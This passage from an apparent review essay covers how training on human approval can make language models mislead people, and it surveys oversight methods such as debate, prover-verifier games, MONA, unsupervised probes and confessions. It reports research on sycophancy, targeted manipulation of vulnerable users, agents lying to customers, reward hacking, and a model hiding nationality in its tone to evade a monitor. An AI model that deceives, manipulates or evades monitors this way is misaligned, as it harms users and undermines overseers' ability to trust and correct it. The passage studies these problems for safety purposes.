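| None | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Approval | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
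| Imitation | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Imitation, then approval | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

In this case, imitation produced the more misleading model. Its summaries read naturally, but on Reddit posts nearly three-quarters of them contained something untrue. Approval training alone produced dull summaries that were almost always accurate. When approval training followed imitation, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy hardly changed, and if anything improved.

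The evaluators were still not measuring what the researchers wanted. They preferred copied text to summaries written by people, even though the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. OpenAI attributes this to evaluators wanting to work quickly, since a copied sentence is obviously faithful to the source and therefore quick to approve.

So approval training reinforces whatever evaluators find easiest to approve. Copying is an honest shortcut, because copying a sentence adds no claims that aren't in the source. The evidence relevant to the larger argument comes from tasks where the answer that is easiest to approve is false.

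### Agreeing with the user

Flattery is one such shortcut. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants trained with human feedback and found that all five were consistently sycophantic across four writing tasks. To find out why, they examined existing records of people's choices between answers, which showed that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models trained on their choices sometimes scored it higher. Selecting answers that scored well on such a reward model, or training an assistant to produce them, sometimes made the answers less truthful.

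These findings trace most of a causal chain from people's preferences to the reward model to the answers, but they don't show how much of the assistants' sycophancy came from it. The five assistants had undergone many kinds of training, and the researchers say only that human preferences are likely part of the cause. Wen and colleagues add that, in the human part of the study, the sycophantic answers that persuaded people came from a model explicitly instructed to deceive them. That part therefore shows what evaluators will accept, not what approval training produces without such instructions.

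Comparing a model at successive stages of its training is a more direct way to look for the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 saved versions of open models from five families, covering pretraining, imitation, preference training and final release. One behaviour it measured was dropping an answer because the user objects. This was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every version with later training.

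That later training begins with imitation, so a model can start giving way before any approval training. Approval training may strengthen this tendency, but it can't be the only source. But imitation may pass on the effects of approval, because the demonstrations often come from models trained with reward.

The same measurements are relevant to latent knowledge. When the user objected and named a different answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Evidence inside the model that its first answer was right therefore did little to stop the model from changing it.

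Most of this research counts how often a model changes its answer or agrees with a user. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) review the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and object that researchers don't ask people how they perceive the answers, even though sycophancy is directed at a person. They also find sycophancy hard to separate from related behaviour. A model that gives way might be flattering the user, or it might reasonably be treating the objection as new evidence. Wen and colleagues' experiment is unusual because it measures how the answers affect the people who read them.

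### Reward from the people being served

Paid evaluators at least have no personal stake in the answer, but developers can also train on ratings from a model's own users, such as thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI did this before the sycophantic GPT-4o update described in a later section. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users in settings that resembled everyday use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception.

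Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everybody else.

An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.6 from anyone, and a manipulative one earns 1 from a vulnerable user and 0 from the rest. Manipulating everybody would earn 0.02 on average, which is far worse than honesty. Manipulating only the vulnerable earns 0.608, barely more than the 0.6 for honesty. But the exponential formula from the first section applies to each conversation separately. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to be honest or manipulative, the odds of it manipulating a vulnerable user become:

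exp((1 − 0.6) / 0.1) = e⁴, or about 55 to 1

The 2% doesn't appear in this calculation. A smaller group slows the learning, because training contains fewer such conversations, but it doesn't change what the ideal model would do. A smaller group also makes the problem harder to find. At 2%, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would expect to find only one vulnerable user.

The formula assumes that the model can tell who is vulnerable, and Williams and Carroll show that models can learn to do so from simulated conversations. However, the researchers chose the share of vulnerable users and how those users rewarded manipulation. The experiment is good evidence that a model will exploit such a weakness if it exists, but it can't show how common the weakness is among real people. It also provides little evidence about paid evaluators, who don't usually have a personal problem that a model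 could exploit.

### Indifference to the truth

A model can also mislead people without agreeing with them or saying anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true. The paper introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to the truth. It also looks for four kinds of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true.

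The tests included marketplace scenarios, a set on political neutrality and 2,400 new scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant. Approval training made bullshit significantly worse. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering also increased some kinds of bullshit, notably empty rhetoric and paltering.

Paltering is hard to prevent by replacing approval with correctness checks. If a seller's assistant describes a phone's excellent camera but omits its faulty battery, a check of each sentence would find no errors. A check would have to cover what the buyer needed to know, and an answer key for that is much harder to write.

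Comparing the same model before and after approval training gives better evidence than surveying finished assistants, because it holds the starting point fixed. But this comparison can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of more training of any kind. Separating them requires a control, like the model Wen and colleagues trained on correctness.

In *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) recorded how a model's internal activations differed when a prompt told it to pretend to be honest and when one told it to pretend to be dishonest. They used the difference to score each answer's honesty. Refusals of harmful requests scored significantly lower than helpful answers in all three models they tested. They argue that a model is lying when it says it "cannot" explain something dangerous that it could explain, and that approval training rewards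 the lie.

This evidence is much weaker. It compares answers to different kinds of question, and "I cannot help with that" may mean that the model isn't allowed to help. The drop was smaller in the one model without approval training, but that model also came from a different company. It is also doubtful that the score measures honesty. When the researchers pushed the activations of the smaller Llama 2 model in the "honest" direction, harmful answers rose from 5% to 22%, but accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 32% to 27%. A second way of adjusting the activations did raise accuracy.

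### Agents that know what the customer is owed

Most of these experiments don't establish whether the model knew the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) checks this first. Its test, KnownLieBench, puts a model in the role of a customer-service agent in one of eight fields, such as airline refunds, security deposits or debt collection. Before the conversation, with no customer present and nothing at stake, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and says what the customer is entitled to. Only the cases it gets right count towards the results.

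The agent then talks to a simulated customer. In the main condition, it has a private note describing a business objective, for example that cash refunds count against its performance. The notes contain no instruction to lie, although the refund note includes an instruction to avoid paying "by any means available to you in the conversation". GPT-5.1 reads the transcript and counts a lie only if it can quote a false claim by the agent.

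Without the business objective, each model for which the paper reports a rate lied in at most 2.1% of its conversations. With it, the average across 18 models was about 25%. GPT-5.5 never lied in this condition and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations. The companies' training methods differed in too many ways for the ranking to show which kind of training caused these differences.

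The knowledge check covers only the customer's main entitlement, so an agent that knows a refund is due may still be mistaken about a fee or a deadline. In about a third of the conversations with a lie, the agent told the customer at some point about the option they were owed. Excluding those conversations lowers the lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7% in the 15 models the researchers could analyse this way.

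### Training the agents towards profit or honesty

The researchers also used the test to train models, which gives more direct evidence about what causes lying. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that lied in about half of the cases before this training. They rewarded some copies when the conversation ended as the company wanted, and others when the customer got what they were owed. In separate runs, GPT-5.1 judged whether the agent had lied, and the researchers rewarded lying in some runs and not lying in others.

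The experiments used three training methods: imitating the model's own highest-scoring conversations, DPO, and a short run of the group-based reward algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The table gives the change in the lie rate, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Score and method | Trained for the business | Trained for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, imitation of best conversations | +1 (−8 to +9) | −11 (−18 to −3) |
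| Outcome, DPO | 0 (−8 to +8) | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| Outcome, group-based reward | +2 (−6 to +10) | −2 (−10 to +6) |
| Lie verdict, imitation of best conversations | +5 (−4 to +13) | −2 (−11 to +6) |
| Lie verdict, DPO | +8 (−1 to +15) | −1 (−10 to +7) |

Imitating the conversations in which customers got what they were owed cut the lie rate from 51% to 40%, the only one of the ten estimated effects whose interval excludes zero. Even this result may be due to chance. If none of the training had any effect, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent intervals of this kind excluded zero. But all five estimates for honesty training are negative and none of the five for business training is, which suggests that the training had a weak effect in the intended direction. A smaller test on Qwen3.5-27B showed the same pattern, but with intervals up to 38 points wide.

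These results don't rule out that rewarding a company's interests teaches a model to lie. The training was brief. The untrained model reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of conversations, compared with 49% for the customer's, so business training had far fewer successes to reinforce. The interval for rewarding lies with DPO also includes an increase of 15 points.

The one clear effect of training on the lie verdicts was on how often lies succeeded. A lie counted as successful if the customer failed to notice it and, in most fields, also left without what they were owed. In conversations without the business objective, imitating selected conversations raised the success rate from 41% to 77% when the selection favoured lies (an increase of 36 points, with an interval from 11 to 63) and to 76% when it favoured honesty. The researchers therefore attribute the increase to the act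 of training on these conversations rather than to what the reward favoured. GPT-5.1 supplied both the training signal and the final verdicts, so the models may also have learned something about that judge.

The agents in these experiments earned reward for a business result or for a judge's finding that they had lied, not for a person's approval, and the customers were simulated. Wen and colleagues had real evaluators and a correctness-trained control, but they didn't test whether their models could recognize the false answers. An experiment that combined the two designs would start with questions the model had already answered correctly, train one copy on people's approval and another on correctness, and then count how often each copy persuaded people of something the model had identified as false before the training.

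## Experiments on getting knowledge and honesty together

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, replacing two easy tests with the full set removed most of the reward for misleading people. Most questions have no full set of tests, so researchers have looked for other ways to use what a model knows without rewarding answers that only look right. They have helped the evaluator, scored steps instead of results, searched for the truth without human labels, and rewarded the model separately for reporting honestly.

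### Debate over a hidden text

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and each earns reward if a person picks its answer. The person may recognise a flaw in an argument once the other model points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves, so the hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. One argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program marked the quotations that matched the story exactly. For comparison, the researchers tried "consultancy", in which a single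 model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A language model that could read the whole story got 92.5% right, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap for the model judge.

The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions and picking the one most likely to convince the judge. With a single consultant, this made the judge less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. In debates, it made the judge more accurate. At least on this task, selecting arguments for persuasiveness is evidently much less dangerous when an opponent can reply.

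That depends heavily on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. Approval training had also already inclined the models towards honesty, and the researchers selected arguments without training the debaters to win.

### Judges who can see everything

A person judging a much more capable model may have all the information and still not understand it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

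In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and it convinced the judge just as easily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When the consultant had an opponent, the judge rejected more of the wrong answers but also doubted a few more of the right ones. Rewarding a model for convincing the judge would therefore reinforce fewer errors if the model had an opponent.

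Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to identify what determines whether debate succeeds. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic improved the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy, and the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic had no measurable effect.

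In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

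Human judges may gain more from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, before and after reading an exchange. About half of them started with a mistaken belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement from debate is real, but guessing would score 50%. When groups voted, with votes weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

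The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. An argument between two capable models may be hard for a weak judge to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two models work through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. With one pair of models, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points compared with debate, but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by about 3 points each.

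### Training a model against its critic

All these experiments used finished models, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is approval training with an AI evaluator, and reward hacking means earning reward in ways the developers didn't want.) A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved competition mathematics problems, and the same model criticised the solutions under different instructions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

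The researchers kept an answer key to measure accuracy but didn't use it in this training. For comparison, they trained one copy without a critic and another on the answer key.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between approval and correctness. More importantly, it kept the model's accuracy near its peak for much longer. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while reward kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't simply stop training there.

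The judge could solve only about 67% of these problems itself, so the trained model ended up better than its evaluator. But Kenton and colleagues also had to stop the critic from exploiting the judge's bias towards long critiques. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, though it also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Training with a critic also used a learning rate a quarter as large and spent only half of each batch on solving problems, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking.

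The paper compares this with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who used easier problems. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate gives the evaluator a second source of information, the critic, but the critic also has an incentive to mislead.

### Correct solutions that nobody can follow

Wen and colleagues' reading model, trained for correctness, gave more right answers, but its explanations were unconvincing because the reward didn't cover them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in mathematics. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic, rewarding only the final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

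The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Before this training, the contractors reliably told right solutions from wrong ones, but they became slower and less accurate as it went on. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to catch mistakes.

As a remedy, the researchers trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each is to be right. The prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on data that includes the latest solutions from both roles, so it learns to recognise the tricks that fooled the previous one.

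Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The helpful prover earns:

- V′ if the solution is correct and V′ is above zero;
- −V′ if the solution is wrong and V′ is above zero;
- −1 if V′ is zero or below.

A correct solution with V′ = 0.8 earns 0.8, and a wrong one with the same score earns −0.8. A correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average earns −1. The researchers swap "correct" and "wrong" for the sneaky prover.

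Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and people found its solutions easier to judge. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, and the prover was much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. This loss may be avoidable, since one model could find the answer and another could learn to explain it.

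The human study collected nearly 16,000 judgements, but the evidence that the sneaky prover's later solutions fooled people better comes from a weaker pilot with ten contractors. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

The method also needs a verifier of the right size. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions were poor and confused. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Training both models requires the right answers, so the method can make known answers easier to check, but whether this carries over to questions without known answers is untested.

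### Scoring the steps

Developers can have evaluators judge each step of a solution instead of helping them judge the finished answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), compared scoring steps with scoring final answers on school arithmetic. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but getting the reasoning right required supervising the steps or using a reward model that approximated that supervision. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.4% of those from their best system had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

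Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues took this further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained a reward model on such labels and used it to choose the best of many solutions to each competition problem. It chose a correct one 78% of the time, against 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. They didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows that step labels produce a better reward model, but not what a model would learn from being trained to score well on it.

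In both studies, people could check a mathematical step when they saw it. But an agent's early step can be harmless by itself and still set up a trick that succeeds later. If developers reward the final result, training also reinforces the early step.

### Rewarding foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that reward. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

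score of a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be

The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer recognises in advance.

One experiment is a small version of the SmartVault. An agent on a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. If the honest plan takes 8 steps and the trick takes 20, they earn 0.92 and 1.80 respectively, and ordinary training credits the step that blocked the camera with the extra reward. Under MONA, that step earns only −0.01 plus the overseer's approval. In the experiment, the agent with the long horizon learned the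 trick and the MONA agent didn't.

The other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that a poor program would pass. The MONA model earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

In the more worrying loan experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's doubtfully,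 and the monitor didn't flag this. Changing the nationality on an application made the model's decisions much worse, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as the remaining information allowed.

MONA worked here even though the monitor couldn't detect the trick. But it removes the reward only for tricks that take more than one step. A flattering reply or a persuasive false argument takes a single step, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy.

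The overseer's estimate must also stay independent of real results. When the researchers instead scored each rewritten application by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the agent learned the trick again and passed nationality to that copy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how much approval can depend on outcomes before MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

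### The cost of an overseer who must understand

In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder. Experts only later understood that "Move 37" was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to get such a move from MONA, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand.

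MONA can still go beyond imitation, because an overseer can approve a plan they couldn't have thought of. But it gives up knowledge whose value people can't recognise until they see the results. In Go there would be no reason to give that up, since winning is a reliable measure of success. Where the measure can be fooled, people can't easily tell a brilliant strategy from a hidden trick, and giving up both may be worthwhile. In early 2025, when agents were much less capable, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still find and fix those systems' tricks.

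### Looking for truth inside the model

Both approaches so far rely on somebody's judgement. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and records the model's internal activations for both. It then fits a probe that gives each statement a probability of being true. The loss for one question is:

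(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when at least one of them is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but uninformative, and give a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are contradictory, and give a loss of 1.13. The formula uses no human labels, though someone still has to work out which end of the probe's scale means "true".

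Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted models to answer wrongly, which suggests it was reading something other than the answer the model was about to give.

But Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss while tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, rather than the truth of the answer. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

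A real probe can only find properties that stand out in the activations. Other people's opinions stand out, while letter counts probably don't. When the team added a fictional character's opinion to the text, probes could predict that opinion instead of the right answer. This is the human simulator problem again, because people's beliefs about a question are usually as consistent as the truth.

### Models with a known secret

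To test whether a probe has found knowledge or opinion, researchers need a model that knows the truth but doesn't say it. Mallen and colleagues built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training them to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The researchers therefore knew both the right answer and the wrong answer the model was trained to give.

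They fitted probes on prompts where the model was truthful and tried them on prompts with Bob. True statements were easier to separate from false ones on the truthful prompts than on the untruthful ones, and the best probe recovered 89% of that difference. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. This last test is close to what developers need to do, which is to fit a probe on questions people can check and then use it on questions they can't.

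The best probe used correct labels, so its success doesn't show that CCS works. Like the password in the earlier experiments, "Bob" is a simple switch that the researchers added after the model had learned the facts. A model rewarded throughout training for agreeing with people might store the truth in a form that is harder to extract, or not store it at all.

### Labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. The labels must also satisfy simple logical rules, for example that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right.

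For large datasets, the procedure is:

1. The pretrained model labels every question, and the program resolves any contradictions in favour of the more probable labels.
2. The program splits the data into several parts, keeping questions that constrain one another together.
3. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on all the others, uses that copy to relabel the part, and resolves contradictions again.
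4. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats.

The method matched training on correct labels in tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, and did better than training on labels from crowdworkers. The models could also guess an author's gender from a piece of writing, an ability most people lack, and the method brought this out much better than human labels did. This is one of the few tests in this area where the evaluators were actually worse than the model.

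The method fails when pretraining has not given the model a strong concept of what the labels mean. The researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than chance because nothing in pretraining had made that preference stand out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this limit theoretically. It treats coherence as a way of favouring labels that are simple to describe under the pretrained model's prior, and proves that this works when the prior closely matches the process that produced the data.

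A widespread myth can also be coherent, and a model trained on human writing may predict it. The good result on misconceptions shows that the method can work despite this, but many writers have already corrected those myths. If everyone believed a myth, the most coherent labels might include it too. Using any such truth detector as a reward can also train the model to get a high score from the detector instead of telling the truth.

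### A separate reward for confessing

The last approach keeps the reward for the answer unchanged and adds a second output. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in 2025 to write a "confession" after the main answer, and rewarded its honesty separately from success at the task. The confessions missed little of the misbehaviour the researchers tested for.

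An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose a model has earned 1 point for a program that cheats on its tests, and can earn another 0.5 by honestly confessing. If confessing took away the first point, the model would end up with 0.5, less than the 1 it would keep by staying quiet. If it keeps the first point either way, confessing raises its total to 1.5. But it still earns the first point every time it cheats, so rewarding confessions doesn't by itself give it a reason to stop. Developers learn about the cheating from the confessions but have to deal with it some other way, because using the confessions to lower the main reward would again give the model a reason to hide its cheating.

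An evaluator also has to judge whether a confession is honest. If the evaluator can't tell, a convincing denial may earn as much reward as an admission, and the model has the same incentive to deceive as in ordinary approval training. The hope is that admitting a fault takes less effort than inventing a consistent cover story, since the model gains nothing from the story. This seems reasonable for deliberate cheating but helps much less with sincere mistakes, because a model that believes its wrong answer has nothing to confess.

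Honest reporting may carry over from simple cases to harder ones. In related work that *Split Personality Training* describes, Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden goals in adversarial tests. But such training changes the parameters the model uses for its normal work, so it could reduce ability. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra parameters, which developers switch off while the model answers and switch on for the report. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main answers, which also means it can't make them more honest.

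### How the approaches compare

Researchers tested these approaches on different models and questions, so the comparison is rough.

| Approach | Ability | Honesty | Questions beyond the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Slightly more than with the judge alone, less than with an answer key | Judges accept fewer wrong answers, if the critic is good and the judge checks | Partly: judges lacked the story or couldn't solve many of the problems |
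| Prover-verifier games | Less than with a correctness reward alone | People find mistakes more easily | No: training used known answers to school arithmetic |
| MONA | Loses strategies the overseer can't see the point of | Removes the reward for tricks of several steps, but not for a single false answer | Partly: the overseer couldn't see the tricks, in simple artificial tasks |
| Coherence without labels | Matched training on correct labels in some tests | Depends on truth being the most coherent idea the model has | Yes, for an ability in which people did worse than the model |
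| Confessions | Main reward unchanged, though shared parameters could affect ability | Reveals misbehaviour without preventing it | Uncertain: counting missed confessions requires knowing what the model did |

Prover-verifier games have the best evidence that people find the trained model's work easier to judge, but the training requires problems whose answers people already know. Label-free methods require the least human input, but there is also the least assurance that what they find is the truth. Debate with training comes closest to the situation in which developers need help, because it improved a model that could outperform its judge, and did so without the answer key. However, its advantage in accuracy was only 2 points, on mathematics problems, and the judge was a language model.

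## Evidence from released systems

Researchers in a laboratory can train two copies of a model on different rewards and compare them, but outsiders studying commercial systems can use only what the developer discloses. OpenAI built all four models considered here, two of which were unreleased when the evidence appeared. It has not published a version of any of them trained only by imitation. It also combines several kinds of reward in undisclosed proportions and made many of the measurements itself. The best evidence about causes therefore comes from training changes that OpenAI has described and from differences between versions of the same model.

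### Mathematics that nobody could have demonstrated

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems, written largely by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

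International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the more famous claims. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Another is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which remains open, would lower that bound to 1/2.

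If a problem was open, no demonstrator could have written its solution for the model to copy, so a correct proof would be a clear case of a model producing knowledge that people lacked. The strength of the release as evidence depends on how many of its proofs are correct, and OpenAI checked some much more thoroughly than others.

About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. OpenAI warns that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. In August, it had published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model, all with Lean proofs that left no step unproven, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves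 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

A Lean proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that formalisation also doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. OpenAI staff misjudged novelty in October 2025, when they announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers, which was useful because the keeper of a website about the problems had missed them.

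### How many of the unchecked proofs are right?

Earlier tests show that language models can write research proofs that are convincing but wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by specialists. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. In June, Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of a second set of ten problems basically right. The October model is newer and may be much more reliable.

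Trying thousands of problems also gives a model many chances to produce a false proof, so even a small error rate on hard problems can make a large share of its claimed solutions false. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 300 out of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but false solution to 1% of the other 3,700. Then 37 of its 337 apparent solutions, or 11%, are false. At 5%, 185 of 485 are false, or 38%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's count.

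The instructions may also have encouraged false solutions. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line of the prompt telling the model that even for open problems "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". A prompt like this discourages the model from giving up on a problem it could solve, but also from admitting failure.

Errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs, thezvi writes. OpenAI says its own audit found the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's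 *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

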